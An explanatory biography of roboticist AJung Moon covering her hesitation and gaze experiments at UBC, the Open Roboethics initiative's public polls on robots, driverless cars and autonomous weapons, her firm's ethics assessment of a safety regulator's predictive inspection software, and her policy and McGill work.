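# AJung Moon's career: from robotics at UBC to the RAISE lab at McGill

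## How did AJung Moon come to robot ethics, and what did she research at UBC?

AJung Moon is a Korean-Canadian roboticist who studies how robots and AI systems affect the way people move, behave and make decisions, and how engineers can build them responsibly. She is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal, where she directs the Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent System Ethics (RAISE) lab. *AJung Moon*, her profile at the Quebec AI institute Mila, also lists her as a Core Academic Member there and the holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment.

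Moon earned a master's degree at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver in 2012 and a doctorate there in 2017. In 2012, while still a student, she founded the Open Roboethics initiative, a non-profit group that asks the public what robots should do. By 2017 she was also running Generation R, an AI ethics consultancy, and she later served as a senior adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. By March 2020 she was an assistant professor at McGill.

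Moon's work belongs to two young fields, human-robot interaction (HRI) and roboethics. HRI is the study of how people and robots communicate, share space and work together. Roboethics is the study of the ethical questions that arise when people design, deploy and use robots. Most researchers in either field could do their work without the other, but Moon's graduate research makes most sense as an attempt to do both at once.

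### From a remark about weapons to a robot arm

Moon comes from South Korea, grew up in Canada and trained as a mechatronic engineer, combining mechanics, electronics and software. Her interest in ethics began when a mentor at her university mentioned that South Korea was developing autonomous weapons to guard the demilitarized zone, the strip of land between it and North Korea. According to *Should we fear the robots?*, a May 2018 interview in the Vancouver newspaper Georgia Straight, she then realized how little discussion there was about what kinds of robots companies should create. The interview doesn't name the mentor or the university, but in UBC's student profile *AJung Moon*, she says her passion for roboethics began during her undergraduate degree, so the conversation probably took place then.

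Moon did not know how to turn her interest into a career. Her mentors told her that to influence the ethical, legal and social side of robotics, she needed to understand the technology in depth. Machiel Van der Loos, a UBC roboticist, then showed her how robotics research could itself serve that purpose. She told UBC that graduate school was the obvious choice after that. This helps explain why she spent her graduate years studying the movements of a robot's arm and head, although she had come to the subject through weapons.

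Moon later gave Georgia Straight another reason for engineers to care about ethics. She said that she, like everyone, has biases, and that a person who builds those biases into a robot can replicate them over and over. On this view, a programmer who decides how a robot behaves around people has already made an ethical choice, even if the robot only picks up parts from a table.

Moon studied what happens when a person and a robot arm, working side by side, reach for the same object. She calls this a resource conflict, meaning that a person and a robot need the same object or space at the same moment. Many industrial robots respond with an emergency stop, which halts the arm immediately and often abruptly. When two people reach for the same object, one or both of them usually falter. This halting arm movement, called a hesitation gesture, tells the other person that who goes first is still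 undecided.

Moon worked on hesitation with Van der Loos and with Elizabeth Croft, of UBC's department of mechanical engineering. Both co-wrote her papers on the subject from 2010 to 2021. The first was a workshop paper from May 2010, and its title, *Using Hesitation Gestures for Safe and Ethical Human-Robot Interaction*, already reflected her interests in both hesitation and ethics.

### The master's thesis: can a robot arm look hesitant?

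In her master's thesis, *What should a robot do?* (2012), Moon asked what a robot should do when its arm and a person's arm are heading for the same thing. The Open Roboethics Institute uses the title question much more broadly to describe its work on self-driving vehicles, care robots and weapons.

She first had to find out whether people would see hesitation in a robot arm, which has no face and almost no posture and can vary only the path and speed of its movement. Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) reported early results in *Did you see it hesitate?*. They recorded people's arm movements, both hesitant and ordinary, in reach-and-retract tasks and reproduced them on a robot arm with six degrees of freedom (six independent ways to move). Then 86 survey respondents watched the human and robot versions and scored whether they saw hesitation. They recognized it in the robot as well as in the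 human. The first of the three studies in the thesis addresses the same question with a pilot experiment and six online surveys.

Replaying a recording is of little use on a factory floor, though, because the next conflict will happen at a different place and time. Moon therefore looked for what the recorded hesitations had in common and found a pattern in their acceleration, the rate at which the hand gains or loses speed. A hand that reaches out and pulls back has to speed up toward the object, brake, reverse and come to rest. She turned the acceleration pattern into a design specification, the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile, which engineers can use to generate new robot movements.

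In the second study, Moon found that observers read movements built from the profile as hesitation, as they had the replayed recordings. In the third, participants shared a task with the robot in person, and she compared its responses based on the profile with the abrupt collision avoidance typical of industrial robots. Participants perceived the hesitation even while busy working with the robot, which is a harder test than watching a video.

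But compared with abrupt avoidance, the gesture made no significant difference to the human-robot team's performance or to what people thought of the robot. This counts against the assumption that a more humanlike robot is automatically a better workmate, though it doesn't prove that the two behaviours are equivalent, because an experiment can miss a modest effect. Moon claimed only that the profile lets a robot convey hesitation in real time while avoiding collisions just as a conventional trajectory does.

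That last point may also be why the effect was missing. If both behaviours just move the arm out of the way, the person learns a little more from the hesitant one but has no more say in what happens next. Moon's doctoral research gave the person more say.

### Gaze and the timing of a handover

Moon stayed at UBC for her doctorate, in part to keep working with the people who had helped her start the Open Roboethics initiative. In 2013 she won a Vanier Scholarship, a Canadian award for doctoral students. According to UBC (2013), the scholarship was worth $50,000 a year for three years and went to 165 new scholars across Canada. UBC's *Young researchers receive $4.8 million boost* (2013) lists her field only as robotics. Moon said that choosing two very young fields carried a lot of risk of failure, and that the award reassured her the risk was worth taking.

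Her 2017 UBC doctoral thesis, *Negotiating with robots*, starts from the observation that partners who have agreed on a task still have to work out how, when and where to do it as they go. People settle much of this without speaking. Moon first asked whether a robot's nonverbal cues could prompt a person to fill in such details, using the handover of an object as her test case.

*Meet Me where I’m Gazing* (Moon, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) reports the main published experiment. The team first studied how people hand objects to each other. Twelve volunteers took turns handing over water bottles, and the researchers went through video of the 120 handovers frame by frame to see where the giver looked. In 68% of them, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands and made no eye contact. In another 13%, the giver did the same but looked up at the receiver's face at about the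 moment the receiver touched the bottle.

The researchers then programmed both patterns into a PR2, a humanoid robot with two arms and a movable head, using the direction of its head to represent gaze. In a baseline condition, the head stayed pointed at the ground while the arm extended. The arm's movement and the handover location were the same every time, so only the direction of the head differed.

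The team ran the experiment on the day of a university orientation event to get people who had never worked with the robot. Six of the 102 volunteers did not follow the instructions, which left 96. Each received two bottles, under two of the three conditions, and could take each bottle whenever it felt right. Infrared sensors along the edge of the table recorded when a hand crossed it. The team analysed only the first handover for timing, because people reached sooner the second time whatever the robot did.

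| Direction of the robot's head | Mean time until the person reached | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the ground | 2.54 s | 0.76 s |
| Toward the handover location | 1.91 s | 0.52 s |
| Toward the handover location, then the person's face | 2.26 s | 0.79 s |

The arm took about 2.02 seconds to arrive. When the head was turned toward the handover location, people on average started reaching just before the arm stopped, compared with half a second after it stopped in the baseline condition. This difference of 0.63 seconds is nearly one standard deviation, a large effect for a turn of the head, and was the only statistically significant difference among the three conditions.

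Moon and colleagues had expected eye contact to help with timing too, and were surprised when it didn't. They suggested that people may have begun to reach, noticed the robot's head come up, and paused to look back at it. On the questionnaire, more people preferred the version with eye contact (21 to 11 against the handover-location cue alone, 19 to 13 against the baseline). However, the overall differences were not significant, and participants tended to prefer whichever handover came second. Twelve people wrote approvingly about the eye contact or the head movement, and another twelve wrote that they had noticed no difference between their two handovers.

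All the participants were new to the robot, however, and people who hand things over all day may stop attending to its gaze, as the researchers suspect humans do with each other. Someone who reaches earlier may also grab the bottle before the gripper is ready to release it, pull hard and drop it. The paper won the best paper award at the 2014 ACM/IEEE Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, and Moon pursued the question with Minhua Zheng, Croft and Max Meng in *Impacts of robot head gaze on robot-to-human handovers* (2015). In that study, receivers found the robot more likeable and more humanlike when it looked at their face.

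### Letting the robot negotiate

In the second half of her doctorate, Moon returned to hesitation, which can communicate in both directions, unlike a gaze cue from a robot to a person. She described how people hesitate with each other in *The Cobot Experience* (2020), an interview with Emmet Cole for the robotics company Robotiq ("cobot" is short for collaborative robot). When two people reach for the same object, they make many hesitant, jerky movements while each decides whether to yield or grab it. Each person can read the other's movements and respond, so the exchange works as a short negotiation without words.

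Moon extracted the features of these exchanges and built the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, a program that recreates them. It generates the arm's path in real time, in response to what the person does. The earlier profile let a robot show hesitation while it avoided a collision. With the generator, a robot can hesitate and then still reach for the object, depending on how the person responds.

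She tested it in tasks she had designed so that conflicts over resources would often arise spontaneously. In her thesis, Moon reported that this time conflicts were resolved faster and the outcome of the shared task was significantly better, with no loss of safety for the user. The journal version, *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021), came four years later and reported positive results for the generator compared with a robot that simply stopped. Its co-authors included Croft, Van der Loos and Aude Billard of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. In the Robotiq interview, Moon said that pairs finished "much faster" when the robot negotiated than when it always yielded, but she gave no figure.

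The comparison matters because a robot that always gives way will lose time in a task full of conflicts. Moon had also found that people tend to yield to a robot designed to be very persistent. Some of the gain could therefore come from the robot getting its way more often rather than from the hesitation itself. Separating the two effects would require varying how readily the robot yields. The generator has a setting for this, but Moon told Cole that, as of 2020, she had not yet studied the effect of changing it.

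That setting also raises an ethical problem, because a company that can adjust how persistent its robots are can also affect how often its workers back down. Moon raised a similar case in the same interview. People tend to match the pace of a robot they work with, so a factory could speed up its staff by subtly speeding up its machines. She asked what this would do to workers' bodies and minds over the long term, and at what point a machine's influence on people at work becomes harmful. In her own experiments, changing how a robot moved its head or arm had been enough to change what people did.

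*Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026) cites Moon's acceleration profile as prior work that treats hesitation as a readable social cue with a definite structure. Moon's robot hesitates to signal doubt about who should go first, whereas the newer work is about a robot signalling doubt about whether it will succeed. To collect examples, the researchers recruited 14 dancers, who acted out slight, significant and extreme hesitancy while reaching toward a Jenga tower; 11 of them also guided a robot arm through the movement by hand. The researchers gathered new data because the same pause can look like politeness from one robot and a malfunction from another, depending on the robot's body and the task, so Moon's profile may not suit other settings.

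## What was the Open Roboethics initiative, and what did it find?

Moon used the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi) to ask the public questions that training in engineering doesn't settle, such as how persistent a robot should be when a person is in its way. Between 2012 and 2016, its members polled people about robots at home, driverless cars and weapons, and in one pilot study they programmed a robot to act on the answers.

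### An open community

Moon presented the idea in April 2012 at the first We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. Her co-authors were Ergun Calisgan, Fiorella Operto, Gianmarco Veruggio and Machiel Van der Loos. The programme lists their talk, *Open Roboethics: Establishing an Online Community for Accelerated Policy and Design Change*, as work in progress. The writer David Solomonoff described the model as mass collaboration of the kind that produced Wikipedia and the Linux operating system. Policymakers, engineers and users would contribute to the same online community.

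Moon explained why she thought the initiative was necessary in UBC News' *The ethical robot* (2012). Engineering standards at the time did not govern the ethical use or behaviour of robots, and what people consider appropriate varies by person and situation. She wanted an online space where anyone could say what robot behaviour they found acceptable, so that designers and policymakers could use the answers. She also hoped to offer simulation platforms where designers could test a robot's behaviour against those opinions.

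The Open Roboethics Institute, as the group is now called, credits Moon as its founder. It lists Elizabeth Croft, Van der Loos, Veruggio, Operto and the robot ethicist Jason Millar as founding members and advisers. But Moon appears as "a co-founder" in her author notes from 2014 and 2016, which suggests she saw the founding as more of a joint effort.

### The robot and the elevator

The group deliberately chose an ordinary situation as its main example. A robot delivering mail reaches an elevator and finds a person waiting there or already inside. The two can't ride together, so one of them has to take the next elevator.

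The researchers varied three circumstances. The mail was urgent or not, the person was inside the elevator or waiting for it, and the person had empty hands, was carrying something heavy or was in a wheelchair. That makes twelve scenarios. In an online survey, eight people ranked four possible responses to each:

- The robot yields and says it will take the next elevator.
- It stands by the elevator and does nothing.
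- It says it has urgent mail, asks the person to get out and takes the elevator.
- It explains that its errand is urgent and asks whether the person is in a hurry.

When the mail was urgent, respondents thought it most appropriate for the robot to start a conversation and least appropriate for it to do nothing. For non-urgent mail, they wanted the robot to yield and ranked refusing to yield as the least appropriate option. Moon reported in 2014 that neither result depended on whether the person was in a wheelchair or carrying a load.

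The team then used the rankings to train a PR2, the same type of robot Moon used in her handover experiment. A machine-learning program tried different responses to each scenario. It received the largest reward for the response people had ranked most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one ranked least appropriate, and it kept training until it consistently chose the top-ranked response. In use, the robot matched its situation to the closest of the twelve scenarios and gave the response learned for that scenario.

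Moon concluded that ethical behaviour depends heavily on context and communication and is not a set of inflexible rules. Her data support the claim about communication better than the claim about context. Only the urgency of the mail changed which responses came first and last, so one short rule covers what the robot learned: talk to the person if the mail is urgent, and otherwise yield. A larger group might have cared about the wheelchair, but eight people are too few to tell. The preference for talking fits Moon's research on robots that negotiate by hesitating.

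The Open Roboethics Institute wrote in *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* that it had brought stakeholders' moral and social norms into the design process. The study did show that survey answers can directly control a robot. But because the robot always picks the most popular response, anyone who disagrees with the majority has no influence on what it does. This limitation is minor at an elevator but would be more serious in a car crash. The team presented the study at We Robot in 2013, and it later became a chapter in the book *Robot Law*.

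### Driverless cars

In 2014 ORi ran a series of reader polls with the robotics news site Robohub. The best known used Millar's Tunnel Problem, in which you are alone in a driverless car on a mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of a tunnel. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that 64% of just over 110 respondents wanted the car to drive on. Nearly half found the question easy, whichever answer they gave. Asked who should decide how the car responds, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

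ORi also asked for reasons and published them on Robohub in *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014). The most common reason for driving on (32%) was that the child was at fault for being there. The most common reasons for swerving (36%) were altruistic, such as always putting a child's life first.

By contrast, in Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) the following month, 52% of respondents wanted cars in unavoidable crashes to minimize overall harm to passengers and pedestrians, and only 13% wanted them to protect passengers at pedestrians' expense. Yet when the car had to hit a motorcyclist either with or without a helmet, only 2% chose to hit the one with the helmet, who was more likely to survive. Almost half preferred to leave the choice to chance, and another 30% said the car shouldn't be able to detect helmets.

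The respondents were Robohub readers, and in the Tunnel Problem poll 93 were men and 20 were women. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of public opinion. The inconsistency is more informative because it may mean that people favour the passenger when they imagine themselves in the car but favour least harm when asked for a general rule. If so, a designer who wants to follow public opinion has to choose which question to ask.

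### The 2015 poll on autonomous weapons

Moon had first become interested in ethics because of weapons, and she had already surveyed the public about them. In a survey published in 2012, she, Van der Loos and their colleague P. Danielson asked whether remotely controlled Predator drones should carry lethal weapons, and then whether anyone should develop fully autonomous armed ones. Participants answered yes, no or neutral and gave a reason, or voted for a reason someone else had written. People who accepted the remote-controlled drone tended to give practical reasons, such as the safety of soldiers. When the same people rejected the autonomous version, they argued on principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

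These reasons helped ORi design a much larger poll, which it published as *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). Moon led the survey design and Millar the analysis. The poll compared remotely operated weapons, where a person somewhere else decides to use lethal force, with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), where the machine makes that decision without human intervention.

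The legal argument for asking the public comes from the Martens Clause, a passage in the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions. In cases that existing law doesn't cover, the clause places people under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience". Legal scholars disagree about how to apply it, but ORi took it as a reason to find out what the public thinks.

Anyone could take the survey online. On 10 April 2015, three days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions?* (2015) invited readers to take part. Volunteers translated and shared the survey, which was available in 14 versions, including English and two forms of written Chinese. ORi described these as covering all major spoken languages, although Hindi, Bengali and Japanese were missing.

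By the time of the report in November, 1,002 people from 54 countries had responded, and at least 915 had answered all six main questions. The largest groups came from the United States (203), Canada (167), South Korea (100), Mexico (63) and the United Kingdom (50). The other 49 countries averaged fewer than nine respondents each. The average age was 34. Of those who completed the survey, 11% had served in the military and 44% had a family member who had served or was serving.

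Four of the questions produced the main results:

| Question | Most common answer | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| If your country goes to war, would you support using LAWS over remotely operated weapons? | No: 71% | 1,000 |
| If another country attacks yours, would you rather face LAWS than remotely operated weapons? | No, remotely operated: 60% | 1,002 |
| If the world is to ban certain types of LAWS, which should it ban? | All types (air, sea and land): 67% | 957 |
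| Should anyone develop or use LAWS? | No: 56% | 915 |

In the other two questions, respondents chose the main reason to support LAWS and the main reason to reject them. The options in favour included lower costs and protecting soldiers from physical or psychological harm. The options against included unclear responsibility when things go wrong and the risk of the technology falling into the wrong hands.

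ORi reported in its summary that 67% want an international ban on all types, but the question took a ban as given and asked what it should cover. Only 14% answered that it should cover none of them. The last question in the table measures opposition more directly, and the figure there is 56%. ORi also reported that 85% opposed using LAWS for offence. That includes the 56% and another 29% who would allow countries to develop such weapons, either for defence only or on condition that no one ever used them. A majority of respondents opposed LAWS on every measure, but the size of the majority depended a lot on the question.

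### What the poll can show

People chose whether to take part, so those with strong views on killer robots, or with friends in robotics, were probably more likely to answer. Such a sample can show which opinions exist and how the same people respond to different questions, but not what share of the world's population, or of any one country's, holds an opinion.

In its *2015 Report*, the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi) acknowledged that it had not collected a representative number of responses from all 54 countries, but said that the combined results still showed its respondents' reluctance to endorse autonomous weapons. That is a fair claim about the respondents, but the headline of the group's own Robohub article, *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*, goes much further than the data allow. ORi kept the survey open in the hope of reaching under-represented countries, but collecting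 more answers in the same way would not remove the bias.

In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, a paper for We Robot the next year, Millar and Moon (2016) defended the wording of the poll but did not discuss who had chosen to answer it. They argue that questions about a particular use of a weapon often measure opinions about the use rather than the weapon. If a poll asks whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism, people can answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. They think a 2012 poll by the Washington Post and ABC News had this problem when it asked about drone strikes on terrorist suspects. ORi's first two questions therefore named no enemy or mission and explained the difference between the two kinds of weapon.

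Michael Horowitz, who ran two surveys on autonomous weapons in 2015, disagreed. He argued that without context, people will rely on films such as The Terminator, and that answers to a general question don't show whether people dislike autonomous weapons in particular or weapons in general. Millar and Moon replied that scenarios also introduce biases, for instance when a question describes the robot as protecting soldiers. They preferred giving a short definition of the technology, but admitted that nobody had yet measured how strongly these biases affect polls on weapons. ORi's direct comparison with remotely operated weapons partly answers Horowitz's second point.

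They also acknowledged that listing reasons for and against LAWS before the final question may have influenced the answers to it. They thought open-ended questions would have been better, but ORi could not have handled free-text answers in so many languages.

Later polls give some idea of how representative ORi's sample was. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports an online survey the company conducted for Human Rights Watch, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The survey found that 61% opposed the use of LAWS, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. A similar Ipsos survey in 2017 found 56% opposed. ORi's 56% is close to both, so its volunteers may not have been very unusual overall. But Ipsos also found large differences between countries, with 74% opposed in South Korea and 50% in favour in India. ORi's poll was too small to measure most of these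 differences, and it had no Hindi version.

### From the poll to the United Nations

ORi released its results on 9 November 2015. Four days later, Moon delivered a statement on public opinion to a meeting of states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss LAWS. According to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW*, the states agreed to keep discussing the subject informally, with another meeting of experts the following April.

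Moon then moved from reporting public opinion to giving technical advice when she joined the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons. In 2017 she contributed to two of its reports, one on the technology and its applications and the other on computational methods. In 2021 she and C. Lin wrote a paper on open-source licences, the terms on which programmers let others reuse their code. The subject is relevant to weapons because freely available robot software can end up in them.

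### From initiative to institute

In 2017 the group incorporated as a non-profit, with Moon, Millar and Shalaleh Rismani as directors. It turned toward research and consulting, and did the consulting through a separate company, Generation R. It also began working with the Korea Transport Institute on English and Korean surveys about semi-autonomous cars. By the time Moon took leave as director until June 2019 to work for a UN panel, the group had become the Open Roboethics Institute.

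Moon stepped down as director in 2022 after ten years and is now an adviser. Rismani is executive director. The institute focuses on teaching and free resources, including a 2019 toolkit for finding ethical problems in AI projects. In 2021 it started reading and discussion groups for undergraduates, with branches at McGill, Waterloo and Guelph, and in 2024 it published a guide for people who want to start their own. It still tries to involve the public in policy. Open Roboethics Institute's *Community Roundtable* announces an event to help people contribute to Canada's national consultation on AI.

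## What did she do as a consultant and policy adviser?

In 2017, the year she finished her doctorate, Moon began offering ethical advice on AI through her firm, Generation R Consulting, which operated from UBC. The firm analysed AI and robotic systems for organizations that planned to use them, looked for ethical problems the systems might cause and recommended changes. The Open Roboethics Institute called the firm the "do" part of its think tank. In *How to make Artificial Intelligence fair, transparent and accountable*, Moon (2018) advised starting this process before the design phase because, as she had told UBC, harmful effects are much harder to reverse once an organization is using the system.

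Sources differ on whether Moon founded the firm alone. UBC News (2018) and Stemettes' *Meet Dr AJung Moon* (2022) call her the founder, but her UBC student profile calls her a co-founder. "Co-founder" is probably more accurate, because the Open Roboethics Institute's *About Us* page says the institute launched the consultancy, and the institute's directors, Moon, Millar and Rismani, also made up the firm's team in 2018. Moon was chief executive and Rismani was chief innovation officer. The institute's 2019 toolkit, Foresight into AI Ethics, is a free version of the firm's method. The firm eventually merged into the institute, which announced the merger in an undated notice.

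### The 2017 safety assessment

Generation R's best-documented client is the BC Safety Authority, now Technical Safety BC, which oversees boilers, electrical systems, elevators, ski lifts and other equipment in British Columbia. Technical Safety BC's *Physical inspections* (2019) reports more than 250,000 installation and operating permits a year, far too many for safety officers to check in person. The regulator therefore tries to inspect the sites most likely to be dangerous.

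Its officers already used software called the Resource Allocation Program to choose inspections. The old version scored each permit by multiplying a fixed set of factors by fixed weights and adding the results. Two cut-offs then sorted electrical permits into three groups. With cut-offs of 80 and 200, for example, the program would waive inspection for a permit that scored 50, leave the decision to the officer for one that scored 150, and require inspection for one that scored 250.

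The new version would use machine learning to find patterns in past inspections. For each permit, it would estimate the probability that an officer would find a high hazard, meaning one rated 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Meeting the challenge of artificial intelligence with safety in mind*, Catherine Roome (2018), then the regulator's chief executive, recalled employees' concerns that the system could invade privacy, misjudge risks or replace human workers.

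Generation R Consulting delivered its report, *Ethics Analysis of Predictive Algorithms*, on 31 July 2017. The assessors had studied the technology, the working relationships around it and the values of the people it would affect, looking for possible conflicts. They interviewed 21 people at the regulator, including safety officers, developers, managers and senior leaders. They also examined the factors in the old program, the officers' software and the application forms for electrical permits. They concentrated on the use of the predictions in officers' daily choice of inspections, though the regulator was also considering using them for senior management decisions and public reporting.

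Generation R's assessors did not interview the public or the "duty holders", who own, install or operate the equipment, because they considered those interviews outside the scope of the project. Richmond News' *B.C. firm tackles ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* incorrectly reports that Generation R interviewed every stakeholder group the technology would affect.

### A wasted inspection or a missed accident

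Moon told Georgia Straight that one of the regulator's employees had pointed out what could happen if a prediction was wrong. If the program predicts a hazard that isn't there (a false positive), an officer wastes a trip. If it misses a real hazard (a false negative), an officer may not visit, and a serious accident may follow. The regulator can catch more hazards by sending officers to sites with lower predicted probabilities, but more trips will be wasted.

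The best cut-off depends on how bad each error is. Suppose missing a hazard at a house is ten times as bad as a wasted trip, and missing one at a school is a hundred times as bad. Then a trip to the house is worth making when the probability of a hazard is above about 9%, and a trip to the school when it is above about 1%.

Those numbers are only an illustration, but Generation R Consulting also contrasted a suburban house with a school. The assessors recommended that the regulator work out how serious a missed hazard would be for each type of site and inspection, and decide explicitly how much of that risk to accept. Where it could accept very little, it could require an inspection whatever the program predicted, as it already did for work done under homeowner permits. But if it required this everywhere, it would be back to inspecting nearly everything.

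### What the interviews revealed

Many officers already distrusted the old program. When the assessors asked officers how it calculated a score, none of them mentioned the breakdown that the software displayed. Some thought the score measured the risk at a site, and others thought it only set the order of their work. They also disliked the label "mandatory", because the program often sent them to sites with no serious hazard. One said "it drives [me] crazy" to pass places that needed attention on the way to one that only a computer had marked as important. Officers could waive a mandatory inspection if they gave a reason. Generation R suggested showing them the new probability as information, separate from any label that looked like an order.

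The assessors also warned that the new program could make discrimination worse, because officers choose which sites to inspect and the program learns from what they find. In their hypothetical example, the program gives higher probabilities of violations in a region where contractors of one ethnic group do most of the work. Officers start to believe that the group often breaks the rules, so they inspect its work more and record more violations, and the program raises its predictions again. If the program counts violations without adjusting for the number of inspections, this can happen even when the group's work is no worse than anyone else's.

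An officer might also rate a hazard as more serious because the program had predicted one, which would make the program look more accurate than it is. But officers have biases even without software, such as a preference for nearby sites, and the program could reduce these biases by sending officers to places they would otherwise neglect.

People at the regulator disagreed about what fairness meant. Senior leaders wanted officers to spend their limited time on the permits that most needed attention. Officers wanted to give enough attention to every area they were responsible for, and sometimes thought it fairer to educate a contractor than to record a violation. A program that learns from their records will learn from those judgements too. Generation R advised the regulator to agree on a definition of fairness that reflected both views.

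### The ethics roadmap

The resulting "ethics roadmap" was a list of 31 numbered points, each tied to a possible problem and marked as a matter of design, business or policy. Nine were recommendations and the other 22 were items to consider. The report opened with five priorities:

- Define what the program is for. The old one had so many purposes that officers were unsure what its score meant.
- Involve officers in the design and find out what they need to know about the predictions.
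- Decide how much autonomy to give the machine and how to handle each kind of error.
- Monitor the program's effectiveness, the officers' trust in it and any signs of discrimination.
- Explain which conclusions the predictions can support and which they can't.

Other, more specific suggestions were to give officers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for responding to a prediction, and to give permit applicants a clear statement of how the regulator would use their data, with a way to opt out.

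*How can we design ethical AI systems* (Rismani, 2018) describes two follow-up projects: a way to monitor bias in the data, and a policy on what employees should do about incidental findings, meaning anything unexpected they came across in the data. Generation R and the regulator wrote the policy together after a workshop on the organization's values.

Generation R and the regulator presented the roadmap in November 2017 at an event for a United Nations group of governmental experts. The firm promoted it as the first of its kind, and Electronics360's *Building an Ethics Roadmap for AI and Data Analytics initiative* (2017) repeated the claim for decision-support software. In Georgia Straight, Moon called the assessment the first "that we know of in the world". Her wording is safer because companies can commission such reviews without publishing them.

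### What an audit paid for by the client can establish

The regulator paid for the assessment, helped choose which uses the assessors would examine and supplied most of the material. Generation R still criticized the old program and reported the officers' complaints. Anyone can read the full report and check its reasoning. Hired assessors also get access to staff and internal systems that outsiders rarely see.

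But the assessment could not show that the new program was safe or fair. The program was still in pilot trials, and the regulator had not chosen a final algorithm, so the assessors could not measure the final system's errors. They instead predicted problems, mostly from what employees told them. They had not spoken to the contractors it might wrongly flag or the residents of buildings it might wrongly pass over.

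The Open Roboethics Institute's case study *Predictive Algorithms to Support Frontline Worker Decisions* equates the client's main ethical risks with "barriers to success". That description suits a problem such as distrust among officers, which would also harm the project, but it is less suitable when a small contractor gets too many inspections and never complains.

The 2018 paper *Lessons Learned: An Ethics Roadmap for Real-Time Predictions* is not an independent evaluation either. Three of its six authors (Moon, Rismani and Millar) came from Generation R. The other three worked for the client: Roome, the data analytics vice-president Abraham van Poortvliet, and Soyean Kim, who led a team of data scientists. Kim gave a talk with the same title that October. The abstract, in MIT Media Lab's *Lessons Learned* (2018), presents the roadmap as a response to companies' struggle to identify which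 ethical issues are relevant to them and how much risk these pose to their business.

The regulator introduced machine learning in 2018. It reported finding 77% more hazards under electrical installation permits in the second half of that year than in the same period of 2017, and 61% more under gas permits. In earlier tests, the new model predicted high-risk electrical sites 80% better according to Roome, and 85% better according to Kim, who spoke to the trade news site ConstructConnect.

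These figures measure the program's performance but don't show whether the ethics assessment helped. They also leave out the hazards officers missed, and part of the increase could come from officers giving higher ratings when they expected a hazard, as Generation R had warned. A small change to the software is better evidence of the assessors' influence. Kim said officers could now report through an app whether a prediction had been correct, which is close to what the assessors had suggested.

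### Her views in 2018

In the Georgia Straight interview, Moon argued that because designers replicate their biases, companies should examine the values in their software and tell the public how it makes decisions.

Her example was the Vancouver Police Department, which used machine learning to predict where property crimes would happen and could send officers there in advance. More officers in a neighbourhood will probably make more arrests, including for crimes they would otherwise have missed. Because neighbourhoods often differ by race and income, the police risk accusations of profiling. Moon said that an organization in this position needs a definition of fairness that is "loud and clear for everyone to see". Once the definition is public, people can dispute it and check whether the police follow it, even if it isn't a good one.

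Moon also thought that machines should offer suggestions and people should make the final call. The safety regulator's old program shows how hard this can be to apply. An officer could overrule a mandatory inspection that might be a wasted trip. But the program automatically waived inspections for low-scoring permits, so people didn't have the final say over many of the decisions that could lead to a missed accident.

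She was optimistic about AI overall. She expected it to displace some workers and wanted people to take that seriously, but she thought robots could help in understaffed fields, such as elder care in British Columbia.

### Advising the IEEE, the United Nations and Canada

Moon told Richmond News that the roadmap was partly meant to make up for gaps in legislation. She was also advising organizations that could help fill such gaps, including the panel on autonomous weapons she had joined by 2017.

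At the IEEE, an international association of engineers, Moon served on the executive committee of a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. She also founded and co-chaired the initiative's committee on embedding values in these systems. The committee's chapter appeared in December 2017 in the second version of the initiative's guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*. It advised designers to identify the norms of the community where a system will operate, build those norms into the system and then evaluate the result. The Open Roboethics initiative had tried the first two steps with its elevator robot. As co-chair, Moon shares responsibility for the chapter, but it was a joint text, and its similarity to the elevator project doesn't prove that she wrote any particular part. The wider initiative was responsible for the document's general principles, such as accountability and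 transparency.

Moon next took leave from the Open Roboethics Institute to become a senior adviser to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. António Guterres set up the panel in 2018 to recommend how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. In its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, the panel called for AI systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for, and said that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Moon had worked on both issues, but her role as an adviser is not evidence that she drafted those passages of the panel's joint report.

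From 2019 to 2021 Moon served on the Government of Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the federal government on AI policy. The record of her membership doesn't show which of the council's recommendations, if any, came from her.

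## What does she study at McGill, and what posts and honours does she hold?

Moon's leave to work for the UN panel ended in June 2019, and by March 2020 she was an assistant professor at McGill. The RAISE lab's website gives no founding date, but the earliest projects listed there started in January 2020. She therefore probably arrived in the second half of 2019 and set up the lab soon afterwards. Her promotion is also hard to date. McGill's Centre for Intelligent Machines listed her as an associate professor by April 2026, but some profiles, such as one at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still list her as an assistant professor.

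The lab's members study how robots and AI systems influence people's decisions and behaviour, and try to turn the results into tools for engineers. One of their first projects began in the summer of 2020, when Vivian Qiang and Moon set out to apply the checklists in existing AI ethics frameworks to start-ups' products, to see which ones helped find real problems. Qiang, Jimin Rhim and Moon stated their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *No such thing as one-size-fits-all in AI ethics frameworks*.

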